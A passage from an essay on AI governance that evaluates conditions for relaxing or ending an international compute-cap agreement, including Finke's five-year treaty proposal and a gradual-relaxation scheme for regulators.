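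Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He grades several options by how accurately they track risk, how easily the parties can verify them, and how much freedom they leave each state.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium |
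| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| Countries create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations make enough progress | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours the condition based on progress in safety and other preparations, but that condition is also the hardest to define. In one project he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that had relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too early, so "medium" seems a generous grade for verification.

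A record without incidents is easier to check, but it provides little evidence about what more capable models would do, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident deliberately. If relaxing the limits depended on a joint global project, any state essential to the project could block the change by refusing to join.

In his own recommendation, Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a cap on training compute. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because no one had built a frontier data centre faster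 than that, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

The extension is the weak point, because a country that wanted the limits to end could refuse to agree to it. It would be safer to keep the existing limits in place until the parties agreed on new ones, since the withdrawal clause already lets an unhappy state leave. Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap fixed while methods improve, so the organisation would need the power to tighten the cap during that period as well as to propose how to relax it.

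To relax the cap gradually, felipecalerof suggests setting its path in advance and letting a central body override it as evidence came in. Regulators could combine this with safety cases by first raising the cap for one company, perhaps from 10% to 12% of its compute, and watching for two quarters. Competitors would complain about the head start, but they could apply too. Regulators would learn whether the company's predictions held up before relaxing the limit for everyone.
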